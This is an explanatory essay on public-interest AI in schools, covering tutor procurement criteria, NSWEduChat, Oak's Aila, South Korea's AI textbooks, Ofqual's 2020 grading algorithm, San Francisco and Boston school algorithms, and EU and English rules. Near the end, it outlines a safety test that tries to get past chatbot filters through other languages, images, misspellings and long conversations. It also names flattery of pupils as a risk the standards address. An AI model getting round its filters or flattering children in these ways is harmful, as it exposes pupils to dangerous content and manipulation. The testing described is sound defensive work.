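If the public interest is the sum of individual interests, the authority should accept, because the discount is worth £500,000 and the objectors would lose £300,000. This account includes everyone's interests and gives a definite answer. But it lets many small gains outweigh a serious loss to a few people, and it requires putting a price on privacy, which some parents would refuse to do. In this case it also covers only what parents want, although the work belongs to their children.

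Others see the public interest as a common good, which belongs to the whole community and cannot be found by adding up private wishes. One candidate is children's confidence that what they write for a teacher, including their mistakes, stays in school. If the deal would damage that confidence, the authority should refuse it even though most parents would accept it. But somebody has to say what the common good is, and officials may well conclude that it matches their own plans.

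On a procedural account, the public interest is whatever a fair public process would justify. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that nobody can make valid judgements about the public interest without a political system for deciding between rival claims. The authority would have to publish the offer, hear the objectors and give them reasons they could accept as fellow citizens. Saving everyone else five pounds probably isn't such a reason, so the authority would ask the supplier again for an exemption. John Dewey hoped that people who listened to each other in this way would sometimes change their minds about what they wanted. But a formally fair process can still favour people who have time for meetings. The legal scholar Mike Feintuck argued that procedure alone isn't enough, and that the law should tie the public interest to an explicit value, equality of citizenship.

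Some political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought the idea of the public interest was too vague to be useful. Richard Flathman replied that justice and democracy are vague too, and that vagueness is a poor reason to discard a political concept. That is a good reply in a public debate, but it doesn't help someone buying an AI system, because a court couldn't enforce a supplier's contractual promise to "serve the public interest".

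### Public goods and common goods

Economists call something a public good only if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it, as with street lighting. A lesson plan on an open website comes close, because a million teachers can download it. An LLM tutor doesn't, because every answer uses computing power that somebody pays for, and a login keeps outsiders away. A tutor can therefore be free to its users without being a public good.

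Charging for an existing lesson plan excludes schools that could have used it at almost no extra cost, which is a reason to pay for it from taxes. The government doesn't have to write the plan itself, since it could pay a publisher to write it and then release it for free.

*Rethinking Education*, a 2015 report by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, calls education a common good. This partly means that people should share in creating and governing education as well as in its benefits. An AI tutor could be free to every child in a country and still fall short of this if a ministry and its contractor had made all the decisions themselves.

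### Questions for a supplier

Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari, who study AI and society, combined the procedural account with Feintuck's emphasis on equality. They set five conditions for public interest AI:

- Its promoters must justify it to the public, which includes explaining why it is better than the alternatives.
- It should serve equality and human rights.
- The people it affects should take part in deliberation or design.
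- It needs technical safeguards for accuracy, privacy and security.
- Outsiders must be able to validate it.

Züger and Asghari tested the conditions on SyRI, a Dutch system that looked for benefit fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods, until a court stopped it in 2020. Nobody in court disputed that catching fraud is in the public interest. But SyRI didn't catch it, and the government kept secret how the system worked, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise game it. UNICEF's Project Connect met the conditions much better. It finds schools in satellite images, maps which of them have internet access, and publishes the data. But they still found it hard to tell how the people affected could have a say.

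A school authority can ask a supplier about each condition. The last rows contain four more criteria, about the terms of the purchase.

| Criterion | Question | Document or test that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Public justification | Why is this better than spending the same money on something else? | A published comparison with at least one alternative, such as small-group tuition |
| Equality | Which pupils gain least? | Trial results for all low-scoring pupils offered the tutor, including those who never used it |
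| Deliberation or co-design | What did pupils, parents or teachers make you change? | A dated log of requests, with reasons for each refusal |
| Technical safeguards | How often is it wrong, and who could break in? | Error rates on questions the authority writes; an outside firm's security test |
| Openness to validation | Who may test it, and may they publish? | Researcher accounts; a clause that lets testers publish without approval |
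| Data use | What do you keep, and does anyone train models on it? | A list of every field kept; a request to delete an invented pupil, followed by a search for the record |
| Exit | What do we lose if we leave? | A trial transfer of one class's records to a rival |
| Open code or content | What may other schools copy and adapt? | The licence, and proof that the supplier owns what it is licensing |
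| Independent evidence | Who measured the benefit, and who paid them? | A trial with a comparison group, run by someone with no stake in the result |

Züger and Asghari exclude systems whose objectives are primarily profit-oriented, which, taken literally, would disqualify most suppliers. It seems better to apply this condition to the authority's decision than to the supplier's motives, so that a company may seek profit as long as the authority can justify what it pays. The condition does address a real concern. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the interviewees warn that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label because seeking profit conflicts with serving the public interest. Asking for documents, such as a deletion test, gives some protection because a supplier can't produce them just by changing its marketing.

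The evidence criterion is the hardest to meet. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of over 800. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of American school students. An authority that required a finished independent trial could therefore buy almost nothing, but it could reasonably require the supplier to take part in one and keep the right to end the contract if the results are poor.

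Answers to this question also go out of date, because suppliers update their products after people have met and approved them. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that deliberation should come with ways for the public to contest decisions collectively. For an AI tutor, that might mean the authority has to review the contract in public if a set number of parents sign a petition.

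### A state's own chatbot

New South Wales has built a chatbot for its public schools. It opened the tool to all staff in late 2024 and to students from Year 5 (about age ten) in October 2025. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* described the student launch as the first system-wide deployment for students. According to the NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat*, the department owns the tool and keeps all data in Australia, and the student version asks open-ended questions rather than just giving answers. The tool is free, and the NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool* presents it as a way to narrow the digital divide.

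This is a respectable public justification, and the department deals with data use better than most companies would. But the state doesn't own the underlying models. InnovationAus' *NSW teachers to get time-saving GenAI tool* reported in 2024 that the app used several LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4. If a model's owner raises its price, the department must pay more or switch models. Owning the app should at least make switching easier.

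AIAL's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* objects that "public interest AI" often means giving public institutions the resources to build their own versions of what industry already makes. NSWEduChat arguably fits that description. A defender could reply that the state built the parts schools need: the filters, the student mode and the control over data.

Publicly owned systems raise privacy concerns too. In its *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice*, the NSW Department of Education tells parents that the tool records every question their child asks and every answer, along with a name or other identifier. Some fourteen-year-olds would rather a distant company held that record than their own school system.

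The evidence of benefit is thin. The department tried NSWEduChat in 16 schools and then 50, and cites positive feedback and teachers' reports that it made their work more efficient. These reports can't show whether students learn more. The department also calls NSWEduChat the most cost-effective tool available to its schools, but taxpayers can't check this without a published cost.

New York City has made the opposite decision about children of the same age. In September 2026 it announced that it would bar student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, when students are about 14. Just before term, it was still unclear which tools this covered (Chalkbeat, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, 2026). The state therefore gives a chatbot to ten-year-olds at public schools in Sydney, while those in New York aren't allowed any. Both governments can say they are acting for the public, and there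 is too little evidence on children this young to show which is right.

### Aila and the publishers

Oak National Academy, a public body in England that gives schools free online lessons, built the lesson-planning assistant Aila. *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, Oak's entry in a government register of algorithms, answers the question about validation well. It names the model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) and explains that the software searches Oak's own lessons for similar ones to draw on. Oak also explains why it built Aila when other assistants existed. Its reasons are that teachers wrote the underlying lessons, subject experts checked them, the lessons follow the national curriculum, and the output contains fewer Americanisms. Aila is free to teachers, but in 2023 the government announced up to £2 million for Oak's AI tools, and Oak's explanation doesn't show that these advantages, though real,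 are worth the money.

Many teachers have tried Aila, but they don't seem to use it much. Oak National Academy's *Research and insights* reports 42,610 users and 191,765 downloaded resources by September 2025, which is about four or five downloads per user in the first year.

The claims about time saved show why independent evidence matters. At the launch, Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant* reported Oak's finding, from about 60 teachers, that Aila saved them around three and a half hours a week. The later randomised trial found a saving of 49 minutes. Teachers in the trial without Aila spent only 3.3 hours a week on all their preparation, so they could not have saved as much as Oak reported.

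The trial suggests that the saving comes from a small share of lessons. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers used Aila for about 7% of their lessons. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is about two lessons, with nearly half an hour saved on each. The comparison group spent about eight minutes per lesson on average, so a saving this large is plausible only if teachers kept Aila for the few lessons they had to plan from scratch. Teachers also recorded their own time and knew which group they were in. Still, the comparison was demanding, because the other teachers could use any other AI tool. The Aila group's materials were no worse in quality. The earlier trial of ChatGPT found a larger saving, but, as EEF notes, it compared ChatGPT with using no AI.

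Publishers object that a free state product drives out investment. The *Market Impact Assessment* (2025) by England's Department for Education reports that most suppliers thought Oak had hurt their revenue. One cancelled a planned investment in AI tools for teachers after Aila was announced. The department concluded that Oak's effect has been modest but will probably grow. Sales of classroom resources fell after Oak became a public body in 2022. But teachers' use of Oak was flat until January 2024, and in 2023–24 only 12% used it to plan lessons, while 66% used resources that they or their school had paid for. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the department funds Oak and the suppliers compete with it. The department removed most of the sales figures from the published version, so outsiders can't check who is right.

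The dispute has since reached the High Court, which in November 2026 heard a claim that the government misled private companies about its reasons for turning Oak into a public body (Whittaker, 2026, *Publishers 'misled' over DfE's rationale for Oak quango*). The same month, the Publishers' Association demanded that Oak suspend Aila until it could show that the tool works without members' copyrighted material, some of which publishers had provided during the pandemic. Oak answered that the association hadn't identified any specific material (Kenney, 2026, *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool*). If the publishers are right, Oak has offered some material under an open licence without the right to do so. Oak had already had to take down 34% of its lessons from September 2022, because its agreements with partners who held rights to them had ended.

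### When nobody signs a new contract

The questions in the table assume that an authority decides to buy something. In August 2026, Google made its Gemini chatbot available to American school students of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes schools then struggling to decide whether to allow it. Schools that already use Google's software may not need to buy anything new, so no purchasing decision would require anyone to ask who gains least.

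Google could argue that teenagers will use chatbots anyway, and that a school account gives adults more control than a private one. It can also cite the trial in Sierra Leone, where a Gemini feature raised average maths scores in lessons led by teachers, though this is weak evidence of how an eight-year-old would learn alone with a general chatbot. A school authority can protect itself with a contract clause that forbids the supplier to switch on new AI features for pupils without written consent. It can test compliance by checking a dummy pupil's account after each update.

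### South Korea's textbooks

South Korea's government wanted to use AI to adapt lessons to each pupil nationwide. It left development to private publishers, who competed to supply AI digital textbooks in mathematics, English and computing. The government at first intended every school to use them, but it let schools choose before the launch in March 2025, and about a third signed up. In August 2025 they lost their legal status as textbooks and became "educational materials", which schools don't have to use. By then, Korean press reports put public spending at over a trillion won (more than $700 million).

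Critics said that the government had rushed the programme, and many parents worried about screen time. The publishers say that the state encouraged them to invest and then changed the rules. *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026) reports that several have cut developers' jobs. In the first nine months of 2026, Visang Education spent 37% less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media 66% less, although both companies' sales and profits rose. These cuts suggest that the companies have lost confidence in future demand, but their research spending would probably have fallen anyway once they had finished the textbooks.

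The publishers have also lost two cases in the Seoul Administrative Court, neither of which was about whether pupils learned more. The court dismissed both without deciding who was right. One challenged the decision to let schools choose (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026), and the other was over official fees (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026).

Speakers at a forum in the National Assembly on 1 December 2026 called for a national strategy to secure "educational sovereignty" (박, 2026, *산업 AX 촉진부터 교육 주권 확보까지…“AI 기반 에듀테크 육성 시급”*). The edtech industry's association helped to organise the forum. A country may have good reasons not to depend on foreign software, but the phrase also makes support for particular companies sound like a benefit to everyone. A ministry should ask those companies for the same evidence it asks of any other supplier.

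The programme would have done better on the table's criteria if the government had run a trial in a few hundred schools before promising a national market. A poor result would then have cost the public and the publishers much less.

### Public ownership or competition?

Supporters of public ownership argue that a ministry answers to voters, can give every child the same tool and has no reason to sell pupils' data. Supporters of competition reply that ministries move slowly and make large mistakes. Milton Friedman argued in 1955 that a government can pay for schooling without running schools, by giving parents vouchers to spend where they like. For AI tutors, the equivalent would be to give schools or families a budget and let bad products lose customers. Nobody would then have to decide for a whole country which language a tutor should use or how strict it should be.

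Some evidence supports this view. Many teachers in the Aila trial preferred other AI tools, so a government that made Aila compulsory would have served them badly. NSW restricts students' use of other AI tools on its networks until it has assessed those tools. This protects children, but it also benefits the department by shielding its own tool from comparison.

Competition works well when buyers can tell good products from bad. A parent can see whether a child likes an AI tutor, but can't easily know whether the child would have learned more from a different one, and government researchers could not substantiate most firms' claims. Pupils can't change supplier, and most parents choose a school rather than its software. Choice also serves the private goal Labaree described, getting one's own child ahead of the others.

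Whether an educational AI system is publicly or privately owned matters less to the public interest than either side claims. The two public tools run at least partly on commercial models, and Oak's early estimate of time saved was as optimistic as a company's might have been. Although private firms competed in South Korea, public money was still at risk because the government had made a national promise before it had good evidence.

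The case for public funding is strongest when the product is a public good in the economists' sense. Lesson content qualifies, and Oak's open licence lets even its commercial rivals build on its lessons. Chatbots qualify much less, since each use costs money and companies already compete to supply them. The results of a good trial also qualify, because every school can use them and a supplier has little reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it. The grant for the Aila trial was £433,589. At that price, testing all eight tutors that the British government may help to fund would cost about £3.5 million, compared with at most £2.4 million for building them.

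## What happened when school authorities wrote values into algorithms?

Three authorities used algorithms to award exam grades, school places or bus times: San Francisco's school district from 2011, Boston's in 2017 and England's exam regulator in 2020. A ministry can try an AI tutor in a few hundred schools before it pays for the rest, but these systems are much harder to try out because each family's result depends on everyone else's. The algorithms were far simpler than an LLM and either followed fixed rules or searched for the best timetable. The authorities had said openly what they wanted, so we can trace how each value became a rule and how the rule affected people.

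### England's exam grades

In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's exams, including A-levels, which English students take at about 18 and which largely decide who gets a university place. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades another way, and ministers told it to avoid excessive grade inflation. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual said it aimed to be as fair as possible to students who couldn't sit their exams and to keep grades worth the same as in other years.

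Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject. The grades were so generous that using them would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings but replaced most of their grades with the output of a statistical model, citing research that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

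For each subject at each school, the model predicted the share of students who would get each grade:

$$P = C + r\,(q - p)$$

Here $C$ is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The bracket adjusts for whether this year's students are stronger than earlier ones. In it, $q$ is the share of this year's students expected to get the grade given their earlier exam results, $p$ is the same figure for the school's previous students, and $r$ is the share of students with earlier results on record. Exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

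Suppose Amira is the best of 20 maths students at a school where nobody has recently got an A*. Nationally, 60% of students with earlier results like hers get one, and almost nobody with results like her classmates' does. The expected share for the class is therefore $0.6/20$, or 3%. If the expected share for the school's previous classes was 1% and everyone has earlier results on record, then $P = 0 + (3\% - 1\%) = 2\%$, which is 0.4 of a student. That rounds to zero, so Amira gets an A, although she would probably have earned an A* in the exam. The real procedure had more steps but the same problem, because a student like Amira contributed only a twentieth of her class's record, while her school's past results counted in full.

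If Amira had been in a class of four, she would have kept her teachers' grade. No model can reliably predict results for a handful of students, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in groups of fewer than 15 and used them unchanged in the smallest. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that private schools benefited more than sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for 16- to 18-year-olds. At private schools, 8.3% of A-level entries were in these small groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. The share of entries graded A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and 0.2 at sixth-form colleges.

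The smallest groups can't explain all of this. Even without them, about 47.7% of private schools' entries got an A or above, up from 43.3% of all their entries in 2019. Slightly larger groups, where teachers' grades counted in part, probably explain some of the rest.

On 13 August students learned that the model had lowered 39.1% of A-level grades and raised 2.2%. Two in three students got at least one grade below their teachers' estimate. Most reductions were by one grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place. Tes (2020), a magazine for teachers, put the share lowered by two or more grades at 3.5%. After four days of protest, Ofqual gave everyone the higher of the two grades, which was the teachers' grade for nearly 98% of entries.

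### Was the grading biased?

Ofqual had checked its results by sex, ethnicity, socio-economic status and similar characteristics, and reported "no evidence" that the process had introduced bias. Critics pointed out that, compared with teachers' estimates, the model cut the share of poorer students awarded a C or above by about 10 percentage points, and the share of richer students by about 8. The Department for Education (2020) replied that the model affected all backgrounds at broadly the same level. The two-point difference may also have arisen because teachers were more generous to poorer students, rather than because the model was harsher to them.

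Critics were right that private schools gained under the model compared with the previous year, but Ofqual was also right that the model favoured them less than teachers' grades did. In 2019, the share of entries graded A or above was 20.2 percentage points higher at private schools than at academies, the most common kind of state school. The gap was 23.3 points with the model's grades and 24.5 with the final grades.

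Amira's case could not have shown up in any of these comparisons, because group averages don't show individual results. In a statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) said it had worried about bright students in historically weak schools, and estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be about 1,400 for A-levels alone. Ofqual couldn't tell in advance which of these grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals to correct them.

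Ofqual largely achieved one of its two aims, which was to keep the value of grades roughly stable. The share of A-levels graded A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Ofqual failed to translate its other aim, fairness to students, into the algorithm. It treated fairness as accuracy in predicting grades and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one grade, so Amira's A would have counted as accurate. In tests on 2019 data, the model met that standard for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. The tests also couldn't measure how much harm a mistaken ranking would do, because teachers hadn't ranked the 2019 students.

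When Ofqual consulted the public, 89% of respondents agreed with its aims for standardising grades, but they couldn't see what those aims would mean for any particular student. According to *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a guide from the higher-education think tank HEPI, Ofqual tested 12 approaches and then refused to publish its model early because schools could have used it to work out their grades. That was a sensible reason, but it meant that students were the first to check how the model treated real students.

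Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, concluded that a better algorithm wouldn't have helped, because the public won't accept grades from a process that gives students no chance to show what they can do. His argument is partly persuasive, since even a perfect forecast would have graded Amira on work she never did. But the public accepted the teachers' grades, which were also forecasts, surely in part because they were higher and probably also because they came from people who knew the students.

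The final grades were unfair in other ways. The share of A-levels graded A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, but the increase was 22.1 points in music and 9.0 in maths. Students whose teachers graded strictly gained little from the reversal and had to compete with students whose teachers had been generous.

### San Francisco's school places

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated, so its schools are too if children attend the nearest one. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) began letting families apply to any school in the city. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) studied what happened in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*. The district's first goal was to reverse racial isolation and stop underserved children from being concentrated in the same schools. It also wanted fair access to opportunities and a transparent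 process, and it gave some priority to children who lived near a school.

Each family ranks as many schools as it likes. Siblings of current pupils come first at oversubscribed elementary schools, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores, and random numbers break ties. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) says that the district has used a method called deferred acceptance since 2014. The software first tries each child at the family's top choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, and the others move on to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority. This continues until nobody else can move. Robertson and colleagues name a different method, Top Trading Cycles, but a family can't gain by misreporting its preferences under either method.

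Both methods try to give families what they ask for. If every family in a rich area and every family in a poor one ranks its nearest school first, the algorithm can give them all their first choice and leave both schools as segregated as their neighborhoods. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) reports that the district blamed its lack of diverse classrooms largely on segregation in families' preferences.

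Applications from 4,594 children starting kindergarten in 2017 show how misleading satisfied preferences can be.

| | Children with priority for underserved areas | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Average share of third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The underserved children did much better than everyone else by the first measure, but by the last they still ended up in weaker schools. The priority did help, because only 31.6% of third-graders met the standard at these children's average neighbourhood school. But families couldn't benefit from priority at schools they had no way to reach. One mother without a car told the researchers that getting to one school would have meant walking uphill with a kindergartner who had special needs. A Black parents'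 advisory council also warned that Black children face racism in racially diverse classrooms, which could give a family good reason to prefer a school with lower scores.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that longer lists may be a sign of wealthier families trying to game the system. They also mention a simpler explanation for the underserved children's shorter lists, which is that a family with a 96% chance of getting its first choice has little reason to list a tenth. Still, white families ranked 16.5 schools on average, which suggests that they had more time for research. One parent compared the school tours to a full-time job.

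None of the 13 parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and some thought it was a pure lottery. All 12 households that gave their background included a parent with a degree, and only one household described itself as low-income. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about the families the priority was for, though there is no obvious reason why those families would have found the system easier to understand.

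In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system. Segregation had increased since 2011, and many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, which suggests that families' choices were adding to the problem. The increase alone doesn't show that the algorithm was at fault, since a city's population changes too.

School choice needn't have this effect everywhere. In *School Choice and Segregation*, Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026) studied Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, where priority for children living near a school kept low-income children out of popular schools in rich areas. They found that making it easier for low-income children to get into these schools could greatly reduce segregation without reducing the share of children offered a school they preferred. San Francisco had less to gain from this change because it already put children from low-scoring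 areas ahead of most children living near a school.

### Replacing San Francisco's system

In 2020 the board approved a compromise between neighbourhood schools and citywide choice. SFUSD planned zones of 10 to 12 schools, with most families choosing only within their zone. The district would assign each child a diversity category based on their neighbourhood and use the categories to mix pupils within each school.

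*Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, describes how a Stanford team worked with the district on a map of the zones. When the team entered everything the district ideally wanted, including exact racial balance between zones, no possible map satisfied it, so someone had to decide which requirements to relax. Of the maps the team simulated, only those with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved children in them, but a map with 18 zones put many more children within half a mile of their school.

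Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, quotes a related study by Irene Lo and colleagues, published that November, which concluded that no policy was best on every goal. Zones with places reserved for diversity would keep children close to home but reduce choice. Citywide choice with similar reserves and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict where their children would go.

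The district postponed the zones, citing "district circumstances" (SFUSD, *April 2025 Update*, 2025), and never put them into use. On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for a different plan, which guarantees every child a place at a school near home and still lets families apply to citywide programmes such as language immersion. In a survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said another option, which would have let families apply to any school with spare places, would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the plan the board chose (Maxwell, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, 2026).

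Board members who supported the plan justified overriding the survey by arguing that citywide choice helps families with the time to work the system, while the schools those families leave lose pupils and money. Board member Matt Alexander called the lottery an escape route that does nothing for those schools. Some parents replied that the plan would take that escape route away from poorer families, especially in the southeast of the city. Their worry is reasonable, since about three-quarters of the children who used the priority in 2017 had enrolled outside the low-scoring areas.

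The outcome depends on where the district draws its boundaries and whether it improves the weakest schools, neither of which is settled. According to SFUSD (2026), the district will invest first in the most underserved neighbourhoods, the board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will apply to children enrolling for 2028–29. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that many families doubt the new system will work. The district now stresses predictability and says that a child's school shouldn't depend on luck. That is a legitimate goal, but it was not the district's first priority in 2011.

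### Boston's buses and school hours

Boston's school buses are expensive to run, partly because some schools draw pupils from 20 zip codes. In 2017 the district brought in Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT to find better routes. The 74, an education news outlet, reports that their algorithm took 30 minutes to do work that had taken ten people 3,000 hours. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, says it took 50 buses off the road. This saved about $5 million a year.

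The team then looked at when schools start. A bus can serve two schools in a morning if the second starts late enough, so start times affect how many buses a city needs. They also affect children. Teenagers tend to fall asleep late, and doctors recommend that high schools don't start too early. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin described their method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). In outline, it chooses a time for every school to minimise

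$$\sum_{s,t} c_{s,t}\,a_{s,t} + \sum_{s,t}\sum_{s',t'} b_{s,t,s',t'}\,a_{s,t}\,a_{s',t'}$$

where $a_{s,t}$ is 1 if school $s$ starts at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds a penalty, $c_{s,t}$, for each school with an undesirable time, such as a high school that starts at 7:20. The second adds the bus costs, which depend on pairs of schools because a bus can go from one to the other. If a later start for one high school needs three more buses, the size of the penalty decides whether the high school gets it. Officials have to choose those sizes.

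In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved new priorities for start times, and the district published a timetable based on them. The share of high-school students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. The district also expected to save money on buses and promised to spend it in schools. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the Boston Globe that the plan would distribute the best start times more evenly between racial groups than the old timetable did.

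Parents were furious because most schools would have new hours, and some elementary schools would start at 7:15 and send children home in the early afternoon. Thousands signed a petition and crowds came to meetings. The superintendent withdrew the timetable within weeks. K-12 Dive reports that Bertsimas later said, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture."

The parents' objection was stronger than this suggests. The published goals covered which start times are good for children of a given age, so an objective built on them treats a two-hour change the same as a ten-minute one, as long as the new time is a good one. But a two-hour change can mean finding a new childminder or asking for a different shift, which is harder for a cleaner on fixed hours than for a lawyer who can work from home. A timetable can therefore distribute start times evenly by race and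 income and still be harder on poorer families. The team could have added a penalty for each hour of change, though this would have reduced the savings.

Boston kept the bus routes, which saved money without making any family reorganise its day. Delarue later helped San Francisco redesign start times at 133 schools, and UVA Darden presents that project as a success that drew on lessons from Boston. So parents can accept start times designed with an algorithm. Boston's start-time plan failed when the district turned priorities that everyone could support into a specific time for each school.

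### Did the algorithms only reveal older trade-offs?

Defenders of these systems can say that each one exposed a choice people had been making quietly for years. Boston's old timetable also gave some schools bad hours, but nobody had to defend it because it had developed over decades and families had arranged their lives around it. Once the MIT team wrote the priorities down, people could argue about them, and Crockford and Ito could compare the old timetable with a fairer one. In San Francisco, the simulations showed the board how much proximity it would have to give up for diversity.

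The defence is strongest for Boston and weakest for England. In an ordinary year, exam boards also set grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of previous years, so some good work has always received a lower grade than it would have in an easier year. But an ordinary exam doesn't tie a student's grade to her school's past results. In one, Amira could have beaten everyone in the country and got her A*. The model created that trade-off because, without exams, Ofqual had no other way it trusted to compare students in different schools.

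San Francisco is a mixed case. Neighbourhood assignment involves an inherent trade-off between proximity and diversity, and the algorithm didn't create the city's segregation. But citywide choice meant families had to find out about 72 elementary programmes, which was hardest for those with the least time.

Exposing a trade-off also doesn't settle it. All three authorities ended up with, or are heading towards, an older or simpler arrangement whose values are harder to see. In England, teachers' grades produced a wider gap between private schools and academies than the model had. Boston kept a timetable that made most high-school students start before 8 a.m. If San Francisco's new boundaries follow its segregated neighbourhoods, every parent will be able to understand the system, but it will do less for diversity than the rejected zones might have. People who oppose an algorithm as unfair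 should have to show that its replacement is fairer by the same measure.

The authorities could have found some of these problems earlier with checks suited to the value each system affected. Ofqual could have tested its method on the strongest student in each weak school and reported how many lost a grade, rather than accuracy across a subject. San Francisco could have judged its system each year by which schools underserved children joined, as well as by how many families got their first choice. Boston could have published a draft timetable and asked which families couldn't manage it.

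These checks might not have won people over. In England and Boston, the aims had broad support until people saw their own grade or their child's start time. The families who answered San Francisco's survey hadn't seen which school their address would give them either. To learn whether even the 48% still agree, the board needs to publish the map well before its vote in April 2027.

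## Which values do governments require, and where do they disagree?

Ofqual, Boston and San Francisco chose their own values, but a company that sells educational AI also has to meet values set by governments. Suppose the maker of the algebra tutor adds a chatbot that helps with history essays and wants to sell both in Munich, Manchester, Sydney, Chicago and Shanghai. All five places have rules against discrimination and rules on children's data, but they require developers to build different things, and no single product can meet all their requirements.

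### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI. Four of these are in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or university, or which one they attend
- evaluating what students have learnt, including when the result steers their learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting cheating in tests

The algebra tutor probably falls under the second, because it estimates what each pupil knows and uses that to pick the next exercise. The Act exempts systems that only do minor tasks, unless they profile people, and a running estimate of a pupil's mastery looks like profiling. An essay chatbot that explains the causes of the First World War and assesses nobody is probably not high-risk.

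The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the people and places the system is for, so an AI tutor trained only on records from well-connected towns would be hard to defend in a rural school. Developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if other data won't do, but must delete it afterwards, which is a sensible compromise between protecting privacy and auditing for bias.

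The Act doesn't name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups. Technical standards should supply some of the missing detail, but the bodies writing them are behind schedule.

Public bodies, including state schools, must themselves assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how people can complain, and send the result to a regulator. This duty would not stop a school from reporting that the tutor works less well for pupils who speak Turkish at home and then using it anyway, but other law might. An EU directive of 2000 bans indirect racial discrimination in education, which means putting an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage through a neutral rule without a good justification.

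Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in schools, universities and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. An AI tutor that slows down because a pupil looks bored on camera is therefore illegal, even if it works equally well for all groups. The ban doesn't cover a tutor that infers boredom from what the pupil writes. The European Commission's guidelines also allow software that tracks eye movements in an online exam if it doesn't infer emotions, and emotion recognition in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if the results don't affect their assessment. Madaio and colleagues wanted some systems to be refused rather than made fairer, and this ban is an example.

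The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational uses. Until then, a school in Munich can ask a supplier for its analysis of bias, but the AI Act doesn't oblige the supplier to have one.

### England

England's Department for Education published product safety standards for generative AI in January 2025 and revised them in January 2026. The standards are not themselves law, but they draw on schools' legal duties to protect children and their data.

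Some of the items on filtering are easy to test. One requires filters to work "throughout the duration of a conversation", and another requires them to catch prohibited content in "multiple languages, images, common misspellings and abbreviations". A tester could ask the essay chatbot how to buy a knife without an adult knowing, then ask again in Urdu, in a photo of handwriting, and with the key word misspelt. The tester could also repeat the question after fifty harmless messages about the Tudors, because a long conversation can weaken an LLM's safeguards. The chatbot should refuse every time.

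The 2026 revision added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Broadly, a product should make pupils think before it gives them a full answer, shouldn't flatter them or encourage them to treat it as a friend, and should detect signs of distress and direct them to human help. These standards address real risks, but it is much harder to set a pass threshold for them because nobody has established, for example, how many hints a thirteen-year-old should get before the solution.

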